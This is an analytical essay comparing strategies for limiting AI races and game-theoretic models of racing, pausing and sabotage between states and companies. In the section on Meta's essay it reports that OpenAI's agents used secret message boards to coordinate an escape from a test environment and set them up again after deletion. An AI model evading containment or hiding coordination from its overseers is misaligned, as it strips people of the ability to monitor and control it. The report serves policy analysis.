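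Saboteurs need cyber units, agents or missiles, but they do not need advanced AI. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. MAIM therefore depends on how many states could wreck a project and might do so, rather than on how many have advanced AI. Each additional state that could and might do so raises the chance of sabotage, including sabotage by mistake.

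Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state that stops voluntarily loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. Suppose success is worth V, the chance of sabotage is s, and sabotage would cause the developer a further loss C beyond the programme itself. Going ahead is worthwhile if (1 − s)V > sC. If C is zero, this holds at any chance of sabotage below 100%. At a 90% chance, C has to be at least a ninth of V before the developer stops.

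Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pressing on would have considerable extra drawbacks for a state. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and it would convince its rivals that it was hostile. They also argue that sabotage is useful even against a state that cannot be deterred, because it slows the project and pushes the state towards less risky methods. That may be true, but a developer that slows down because its data centre has been destroyed is not restraining itself.

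### Where the chain may break

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates the argument as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China would then attack and delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Taken literally, the second claim requires an attack, so this estimate excludes cases where China's threats alone are enough. It is therefore closer to a forecast of coercion than of deterrence in the nuclear sense.

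A state could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, without any event as obvious as a missile launch to tell its rival when to act. If recursive self-improvement took only days or weeks, the rival might notice too late. If progress were slow enough, the leader might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall between these extremes, at months to years. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China could watch the right project and still misjudge it.

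Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. But a state that attacks a power grid knows it is attacking, whereas a developer may drift into recursive self-improvement gradually, without ever deciding to do what its rival has threatened to punish.

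Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that AI development is exposed, because it relies on enormous data centres that companies cannot easily put underground and on fragile supply chains for chips. Both could be right, since wrecking one training run is much easier than keeping a whole country out of AI. China would also have to fear American retaliation for any attack on American soil, so nuclear deterrence protects American data centres as well as cities.

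The United States might not back down either. It could move training to hardened underground sites or spread it across many places, and it might assume China was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. On the other hand, Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. If China were worried enough to attack, it might also accept limits on its own programme in return.

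Wohlstetter worried about how to make nuclear forces survive a first strike. MAIM, by contrast, works only while each side's data centres stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might choose not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. But a rival that can break in to damage a model may also be able to copy its weights, which would add another holder of the capability.

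Mazarr argues that this inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, which depended on neither side being able to strike first with impunity. He and his RAND colleagues expect each side to scrutinize the other's AI work almost to the point of paranoia and to misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these tensions under any policy, and that MAIM channels them into graduated steps, talks and inspections. They are probably right that the fear comes from the race itself, but a declared doctrine of sabotage also gives a frightened government a ready-made plan for attacking.

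### Surviving a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a rival's lead survivable. They worry about an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Such a race is driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Rather than trying to win the race or slow it down, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

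Mazarr's version adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, along with close monitoring and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Its most important element is preparing society for attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither side gains absolute power at a single moment. Much of his case depends on this forecast. If recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, preparations made for a gradual transition might not be enough.

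The AI Impacts game from the first section shows how resilience could strengthen restraint. Suppose that, if there is no catastrophe, the player who falls behind loses two units instead of ten, and the leader gains those two. The danger needed to stop a player whose rival is building then drops from 90% to 50%. If the rival is holding back, it drops from 45% to about 8%, because building alone now gains so little. The same level of danger therefore restrains the players much more, because they have less to fear from each other.

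That result requires both sides to believe they could survive falling behind. Mazarr's advice to keep investing works against it, because two countries each determined not to fall behind are still racing.

### Giving superintelligence to everyone

In *The Future is for Everyone*, published by Meta in August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues for distributing superintelligence as widely as possible. He assumes that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, and that a superintelligence controlled by a few people escapes those checks, however good their intentions. He also assumes that defenders will keep their advantage, because law enforcement and the military will have more computing power than criminals and in some cases better models.

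His clearest example is cybersecurity. If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could probably break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, the world would be safer than it is today, because the same AI would find and fix the weaknesses in every system. This resembles the checking version of the distribution explanation, but it works through defence. If attacks fail, nobody has to retaliate and attackers do not have to become more cautious.

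The example compares one holder with universal access and leaves out the transition. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that 8.3 billion holders would settle into a stable balance, given that strategists spent careers working out one for two nuclear powers. He also thinks a period of serious damage might come first. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this by proposing that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can repair critical systems before anyone else has the finished ones. But safety would then depend on the government having a head start rather than on equal distribution.

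Zuckerberg is more hesitant about biology, where he calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is little money in doing so. He wants AI companies to keep working to reduce the risk in their models, and governments to control physical materials and approve treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

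Wroe says Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his strategy, and asks how reliable the strategy can be if the most dangerous use needs an exemption. "Exempts" is a little too strong, since Zuckerberg still opposes slowing science down, but the defence he describes no longer comes from everyone having the same AI. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* raises the more serious problem that Zuckerberg does not explain how to handle a harm that nobody can correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for harmful cases makes sense only if the first ones are small. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta's.

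Zuckerberg describes how the balance of power could collapse in his passage on self-improving AI. He writes that any company that does not let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself "will inherently fall behind", and that a self-improving system might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. At that rate, a developer with 1% of the world's computing power would slightly outweigh everyone else combined, and a billion people with older models could not check it. Zuckerberg suggests that several companies might reach this stage at about the same time, but admits that there may be no way to count on their systems being benevolent.

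Zuckerberg's main remedy is for Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the great majority of it to people's own goals. His own figure makes this difficult, because if a company gives 10% of its hardware to a system that is a hundred times as efficient as the rest, that tenth does more than 90% of the effective work unless people's agents become equally efficient. He also accepts the racing argument, since under his remedy each company takes a step that worries him on the grounds that its rivals will take it anyway.

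Zuckerberg also hopes that AI agents with different goals will check one another. Platformer points out that OpenAI's agents had recently used secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and set the boards up again after OpenAI deleted them. Those agents all came from one developer, however, whereas Zuckerberg is counting on agents that serve different people.

Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead, but allows that if American companies lead by more than a few months, taking more time to reduce new risks may be safer. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. Zuckerberg's essay therefore uses the checking version of the distribution explanation within a society and the racing version between countries.

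### Could a sole holder promise to behave?

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that no state would trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could earn that trust by credibly showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The aim is to keep a rival from attacking first out of fear.

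They describe two main obstacles. First, a promise has to hold after the balance of power has shifted, when the state that made it may care much less about reputation and trade. Second, intentions can change, so a government with no wish to dominate today might develop one once domination became easy.

States often make their promises credible by accepting a cost, but the cost must depend on whether they break the promise. Suppose an aggressive state values dominance at V. If it loses m only when it breaks its promise, breaking it is not worthwhile once m is at least V. If it has already spent m regardless, it compares V − m with −m, so m doesn't affect its choice. Spending money up front therefore doesn't show that a state will keep its promise. An aggressive state would gladly spend it, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable.

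Since V grows with the power of the system, the penalty has to grow too. The more dangerous the capability, the harder it therefore is to believe a sole holder's promise of restraint, which is the opposite of what the danger explanation suggests.

Patell and Guest consider several ways of making the penalty large enough. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, although either side could deceive a machine that has to judge whether an attack has happened. Restricting where a weapon works is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. They call these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

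Developers could also build AI that refuses to help attack other countries. They cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and rivals would have to be sure that no secret system lacked the safeguard. Even a system that always refused might contribute to ordinary research that later led to new weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

The problem is easier if the rival is uncertain. In the paper's model, the rival loses c in a preventive war and a larger amount, B, if the leader later threatens its survival. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of that threat is above c/B. Suppose c is a tenth of B, and the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that it would then abuse it. The combined chance is 12.5%, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers the chance of abuse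 to one in three, the combined chance falls to about 8% and the rival waits. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a promise the rival doesn't fully believe may still prevent a war.

A dominant state might also leave its rivals alone because attacking them would gain it little. Delaney points out that the United States could lose trade and economic growth in a confrontation with China even if it were certain to win. It could also lose cities if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

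### Nuclear weapons as an existing limit

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AGI cannot neutralize other countries' nuclear weapons, whoever builds it first will not rule the world, because a state facing destruction could still destroy its attacker.

They are unsure whether the condition holds, but see good reasons why it might. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not themselves connected to networks that an AI could hack. The American arsenal is divided among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. Better AI could improve the sensors that hunt for submarines, but sound would still carry badly through rough water. Against this, they cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that superintelligent AI could locate the weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones, and they acknowledge that an AI might attack the systems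 that transmit launch orders. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) starts from the fact that military planners have long studied how to cripple an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike.

Command is again probably the weaker point because, as far as the public knows, only the president can order an American launch. Governments that feared an AI-assisted assassination could give more people the authority to launch, or install systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would make an accidental or unauthorized launch substantially more likely. An AI leader could therefore increase the danger of nuclear war without attacking anyone, because others expected their weapons to become vulnerable.

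Even a secure arsenal deters only threats that seem worth fighting a nuclear war over. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that these weapons could stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state far ahead in AI might start more proxy wars and win them, while staying out of the territory of other nuclear powers.

If nuclear arsenals remain secure, a state that alone has superintelligence still faces retaliation from nuclear-armed states. If it held back, that would not show that the AI's danger was enough to restrain it, because the threat of nuclear retaliation might be the reason. Secure arsenals would also weaken the case for MAIM, since a country that can still protect its own territory has less reason to sabotage a rival's data centres.

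### One, two and many holders

The table compares what each position expects with one, two or many holders of superintelligence or something close to it.

| Position | One holder | Two holders | Many holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Could dominate everyone or lose control, so rivals sabotage the project before it gets that far. | Each can watch and damage the other's project, which discourages a bid for dominance. | Misuse by terrorists becomes a danger, so *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for limits on the spread of AI. |
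| Resilience (Mazarr) | Unlikely to gain absolute power, because progress is gradual and uneven. | Stable if both can withstand an attack and neither falls far behind. | More frequent attacks and accidents, which society has to withstand. |
| Wide distribution (Meta) | Could break into almost any system, and nobody could check it. | The two may check each other, but everyone else remains weak. | People and institutions check one another, and defenders stay ahead. |
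| Credible promises (*Demonstrating Restraint*) | Rivals may attack first unless the leader can reassure them. | A rival that catches up restores some balance. | Not discussed. |
| Existing nuclear weapons (Goldstein and Salib) | Cannot safely invade a state whose nuclear weapons would survive, but can win proxy wars. | Not discussed. | Not discussed. |

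## Formal models that vary how dangerous the technology is

Threats of sabotage and nuclear retaliation restrain a state by making it fear others. A formal model can leave out these threats and show whether two rivals would hold back simply because the technology might ruin them both. Economists and philosophers published several such models in 2025 and 2026. In most of them, enough danger can end the race without a treaty, but in one, greater danger does not slow it. The models differ mainly on what happens when one side waits.

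### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust problems

A trust problem is another name for a stag hunt. The AI Impacts game from the first section can be either a trust problem or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the chance that building destroys everything. One player's expected payoffs are:

| Chance of destruction | Both hold back | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 5 | −3 | −10 |
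| 60% | 0 | −3 | −7 | −10 |

At 20%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gains 5 by building while its rival holds back, so it builds even if it is certain that the rival will keep its word. At 60%, the greater danger turns the game into a trust problem. Building alone loses 3, so a player holds back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to build, it still builds, because losing 7 is better than losing 10.

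An agreement to escape a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties, because each side wants to break it even when the other complies. In a trust problem, each side will hold back if convinced that the other is doing the same, so reliable inspection may be enough.

### Racing ahead of safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no risk while both companies stay at or below this level. Once either goes above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and may become more likely the further above it they go. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

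Until then, a company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits in proportion to e^(αA − βB). Here α is the rate at which its own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both companies gain if they advance together.

Two companies at the safe level can race at full speed or "pace" by advancing at speed g and never exceeding the safe level. Suppose for simplicity that disaster occurs at the same rate, λ, at any distance above that level. If both companies race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, so racing together is worse once λ is above that amount.

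When λ is lower, both companies do better if both race than if both pace. A company that races alone does at least as well as if both raced, so either would gain by switching from pacing to racing. The only equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither company can do better by changing only its own, is for both to race.

When λ is higher, in the middle range, either pacing or racing can last, and the outcome depends on whether the companies trust each other to pace. Pacing can last because a company that breaks away cannot keep its advantage. Its rival starts racing too, and both get the payoff from joint racing, which is now worse. Racing can last because a company that slows down alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and gains only a short period of safety before its rival catches up and takes the technology past the safe level.

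Once λ is above (1 − g)α, even that short period of safety is worth the sacrifice. A company with a small lead then prefers to slow down for a while, even though it expects its rival to keep racing. Racing in all circumstances is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is the only one of the two strategies that still is.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The danger is equivalent to a λ of 0.9, which is in the middle range. Each company gets 0.40 times its starting profits if both pace and 0.345 times if both race. A company with a small lead that slows down against a determined racer gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing, so it keeps racing.

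Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in this example and λ is constant, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company gains less by racing when the safe level is rising almost as fast. Fiercer competition, represented by a higher β, also makes pacing easier. It lowers the first limit because a company loses more from its rival's progress, which makes joint racing less attractive.

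High danger reliably restrains the companies only if they notice it while they are still close to the safe level. If they are already far above that level, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they race even under the pacing strategy. The companies can therefore show the least restraint when the risk is greatest, if they have let it build up.

### What secrecy does to pacing

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies can see only what their rivals have released. With a delay L between developing a model and releasing it, a company can race in secret for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. The company keeps this lead even after it is caught, so the threat of a renewed race deters less as the delay grows.

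The table applies their formula to the same example, with a constant λ. One unit of time is how long a company at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Danger (λ) | If capabilities are visible | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Only racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | Any |

Danger and transparency can therefore partly substitute for each other. Two companies that face moderate danger can sustain pacing only if they see each other's work almost immediately, while two that face severe danger can sustain it despite a long delay. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, even when λ is above 1, partly because Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this result. Still, in their model, severe danger makes pacing possible under secrecy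 but does not guarantee it.

They suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, examine models and report on them before release. The companies would benefit too, because each could then trust the other to pace.

### When only the leader pauses

Neither company starts with a large lead in these examples. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine the effect of a lead in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

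A state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses and wins runs none. "Pausing" here does not mean giving up, because a pausing state can still win. It means going more slowly with full precautions. Four quantities determine what each state does:

- The cost of losing control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. If C is 2, catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
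- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's head start, and is zero if the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much the loser of a safe race misses out on. The loser gets 1 − W, so if W is 1 the winner takes everything.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how easily luck can overturn a head start.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on that rival.

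Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, Δ is 0.2 and C is 2. If both race, the leader wins 88% of the time, but the risk of catastrophe is 15%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.88 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 2, or about 0.45. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the leader wins only 62% of the time. Catastrophe is now possible only if the laggard wins, so the risk drops to about 5.7%. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.62 − 0.057 × 2, or about 0.51, so it pauses.

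The laggard, however, chooses to race. If it paused too, it would have a 12% chance of a safe win, worth 0.12. If it races, it wins 38% of the time, and its payoff is about 0.21 after allowing for catastrophe. Both states face the same danger, but the leader has a much better chance of winning safely. The laggard also has more to gain from racing because the leader pauses.

Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". The other three are "preemption", in which both race; "safe harmony", in which both pause; and "trust", in which each does whatever it expects the other to do. With W and σ unchanged, their formulas give these results:

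| Cost of losing control (C) | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust problem | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 4 | Trust problem | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In both columns, whether the states pause depends on the lead as well as the danger. If the states are level, C has to reach about 8.9 before both are sure to pause. If one is ahead by 0.2, a C of about 3.6 is enough, because the leader pauses anyway and the laggard is unlikely to overtake it, safely or not. There are two states in both cases, so the difference comes from their relative position.

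A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W is 0.7, two evenly matched states are sure to pause once C reaches about 5.9. More uncertainty has a stronger effect in this example. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, the threshold for C drops to about 2.2, because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by less.

In this model, only C measures danger separately from the advantage of racing, because the 15% risk also determines how much speed a racing state gains. If the risk were 5%, evenly matched states would be sure to pause at a C of about 5.2 instead of 8.9. The race would be easier to stop, but only because racing would bring a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers. C depends on how a government weighs catastrophe against victory, which nobody has measured.

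### Waiting for the rival to stop

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper is about trust problems in which stopping is permanent. It begins with remarks from January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Companies in a trust problem would talk like this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have a motive to do so, since it gains if its rivals stop.

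In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they do not race forever, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from another step. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

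Two active firms still develop the technology at least as far as a single firm whose rival never started, and usually further. In one example, two firms share a prize according to how advanced each one is, and the danger rises as the technology advances. With typical settings from the paper, a single active firm stops at a technology level of about 1.9, while two active firms may reach about 3.5. Doubling the danger at every level lowers these figures to about 0.9 and 1.7. Both the danger and the presence of a rival therefore affect how far firms go, and in this example doubling the danger roughly cancels out the effect of the rival.

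If a firm takes time to learn that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first may fall behind while the danger continues. When news travels slower than a critical speed, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster is certain, though there may also be equilibria in which both stop. The critical speed is rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. It falls as λ rises, so more dangerous technologies require less transparency to rule out the racing equilibrium.

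With the paper's numbers (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1), racing forever can sustain itself only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival. This limit is very generous, given that disaster would end a race after one unit on average. With a delay of 15, a firm that stops first has only a 1-in-16 chance that its rival will find out before disaster strikes, but stopping is still worthwhile because stopping together is worth 10 and racing forever about 1.2. Other numbers would give a much tighter limit, but the example shows that even poor monitoring can help if the danger is severe and the firms care about the long term.

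Faster news tempts each firm to keep improving its product until it has proof that the other has stopped, so both go somewhat further than they should. This overshoot shrinks as news gets faster.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if each firm suspects that the other is irrational and will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the chance that a rival is rational is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, the firms could either stop immediately or race until disaster. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls steeply as firms become more confident that their rival is rational.

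Improving transparency a little may be worse than not improving it, at least where trust is very low. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, they cannot, because each loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if neither stops, that proof never comes. If it takes less than 0.6, a firm can safely stop first and wait for the other to follow.

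### Racing despite expecting to lose

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion about danger. Whichever party deploys AGI first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the leader receives its value V, less a share S that goes to the follower. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

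- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a party leads or follows, so it cancels out when the party compares the two. Suppose π is one half, I is 1, V is 5 and the follower gets nothing. If D is 10, leading is worth −3.5 and following −5. If D is 100, leading is worth −48.5 and following −50. Leading is better by 1.5 in both cases, so making the disaster ten times as bad does not change the choice.

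Tan's "suicide region" is the range in which V is high enough for a party to prefer leading to following, but too low for deployment to be worthwhile. In this example the region runs from 2 to 12 if D is 10, and from 2 to 102 if D is 100. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places the United States and China in this region now, with both aware that the technology is unsafe but more afraid of the other getting it first.

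Both parties would get zero if neither deployed, which is much better than −3.5. Tan leaves out this outcome because he assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival's acceleration is "the default". Waiting then only lets the rival go first, at the same risk. This assumption separates Tan's model from the others. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a company that holds back may lead its rival to do the same. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses lowers the risk even if its rival races, because the pausing state may still win, and do so safely.

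Tan draws this contrast with a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In their model, both sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. By Tan's account, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust problem. Tan also applies his own method to nuclear war. In that case, a state that doesn't attack keeps the peace, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and a larger D does make a first strike less attractive.

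A developer with no rivals would be in a similar position to the nuclear state, since nothing would happen if it waited. In the example, it would deploy only if V were above 12, or above 102 with the worse disaster. On Tan's assumptions, danger strongly restrains a lone developer, but increasing the danger makes no difference once a second developer is racing. This is the most extreme form of the racing version of the distribution explanation.

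The assumption is plausible if a rival is days from deploying AGI and nobody can influence it, but less so over years of development, when each side can watch the other and respond. As evidence, Tan notes that competition between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning of catastrophe. But competition would also have sped up if the people in charge did not believe the warnings.

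Greater danger can speed up the race if each party thinks it is more careful than its rival. The gain from leading then includes an extra term, D multiplied by the difference between the two parties' chances of deploying AGI safely. Suppose a developer gives itself a 60% chance and its rival 50%. The extra term adds 1 to the value of going first if D is 10, and 10 if D is 100. Tan calls this term the "saviour premium". Both developers can have this incentive, although at most one of them is actually safer. A developer that thought its rival was safer would, by the same formula, have a reason to let the rival win.

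Tan suggests two remedies. The first is to give the follower a share of the prize, so that coming second matters less. In the example, his formulas imply that the suicide region disappears once that share reaches about 45% if D is 10, or nearly half if D is 100. The second is to penalize only the party that deployed the AGI. This penalty does not cancel out, because the follower does not pay it. Tan puts the necessary penalty at 2D, the two parties' combined loss from the disaster.

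### Believing in the danger and bearing it

Even in the models where danger can end a race, it does so only if the parties believe in it, as Carlsmith pointed out about his own example. In Roussel and colleagues' worked example, a leader that put C at 1 instead of 2 would race, however bad a catastrophe would really be. They argue that governments and the public see more danger than they used to, and cite warnings from leading researchers, the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it does not show that any government thinks losing control of AI would be worse than losing the race.

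A rival that sees no danger behaves just like the irrational firm in *Racing to Ruin*, so convincing that rival of the danger may slow the race more than convincing a developer that is already worried.

For the danger to restrain them, the parties must also expect to suffer from the disaster themselves. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it wipes out all a company's future profits, and they leave out harm to the public. If a company expected to lose only half of its future profits, the danger would count for half as much. In the pacing example, a λ of 1.2 would then have the same effect as a λ of 0.6, and joint racing would be an equilibrium again. If someone else uses a company's model to build a weapon, the company may lose even less than half of its future profits, even if the victims lose everything.

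A penalty can make the developer share that loss, but nobody could collect it after human extinction. Tan argues that the penalty would still deter the developer, who can't tell beforehand whether a failure of its AI would be survivable, because the precautions that prevent a survivable disaster also prevent extinction. This works only if the developer takes survivable disasters seriously and expects to have enough money left after one to pay the penalty.

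## Formal models that vary the number of developers

The models in which danger can end a race have only two developers, so they can't show the effect of adding more. In most models that let the number vary, extra developers make a disaster more likely, and a danger that would stop a lone developer may not stop several. There are exceptions, and some of the apparent effect of adding developers comes from other factors, such as a shorter lead.

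### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model that varies the number of developers. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

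A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the least skilled team would by becoming the most skilled. If μ is 6, dropping all precautions gains a team a sixth of what the least skilled team would gain by becoming the most skilled.

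Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and making those wins more dangerous reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. A team with many rivals chooses less safety because it probably wasn't going to win, so it has little to lose by making its own AI less safe.

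If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because this is the highest level that gives the second team no incentive to undercut it. The number of teams affects safety only through the size of this lead, which tends to be smaller when there are more teams. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ for two teams and a sixth for five.

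The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams reduce the risk in only one of these comparisons, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific circumstances.

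They also find that development is safest when teams do not know how close their rivals are. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model companies find it easier to pace themselves when they can see each other's work. The results differ because teams in the first model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what a rival does, so learning that a rival is close behind only gives them a reason to hurry.

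Armstrong and colleagues don't vary how bad the disaster is, but their definition of enmity (e) makes it possible to work out the effect. Enmity is the loss from a rival's success as a fraction of the loss from a disaster, so if the disaster becomes twice as bad and the loss from a rival's success stays the same, e halves. In the formula s = μ/(en), halving e cancels out doubling n. The prospect of a bad enough disaster can therefore make any given number of teams completely safe, but the disaster has to be worse when there are more teams. With μ at 1, two teams are completely safe once e is 0.5 or less, while five teams need it to be 0.2 or less.

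Sharing the prize also lowers enmity, e. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model so that every firm pledges to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half of those profits to causes that all the firms value as much as their own success, effective enmity halves. With five teams, μ at 1 and everyone's capability known, the chance of disaster then falls from 67% to 45%.

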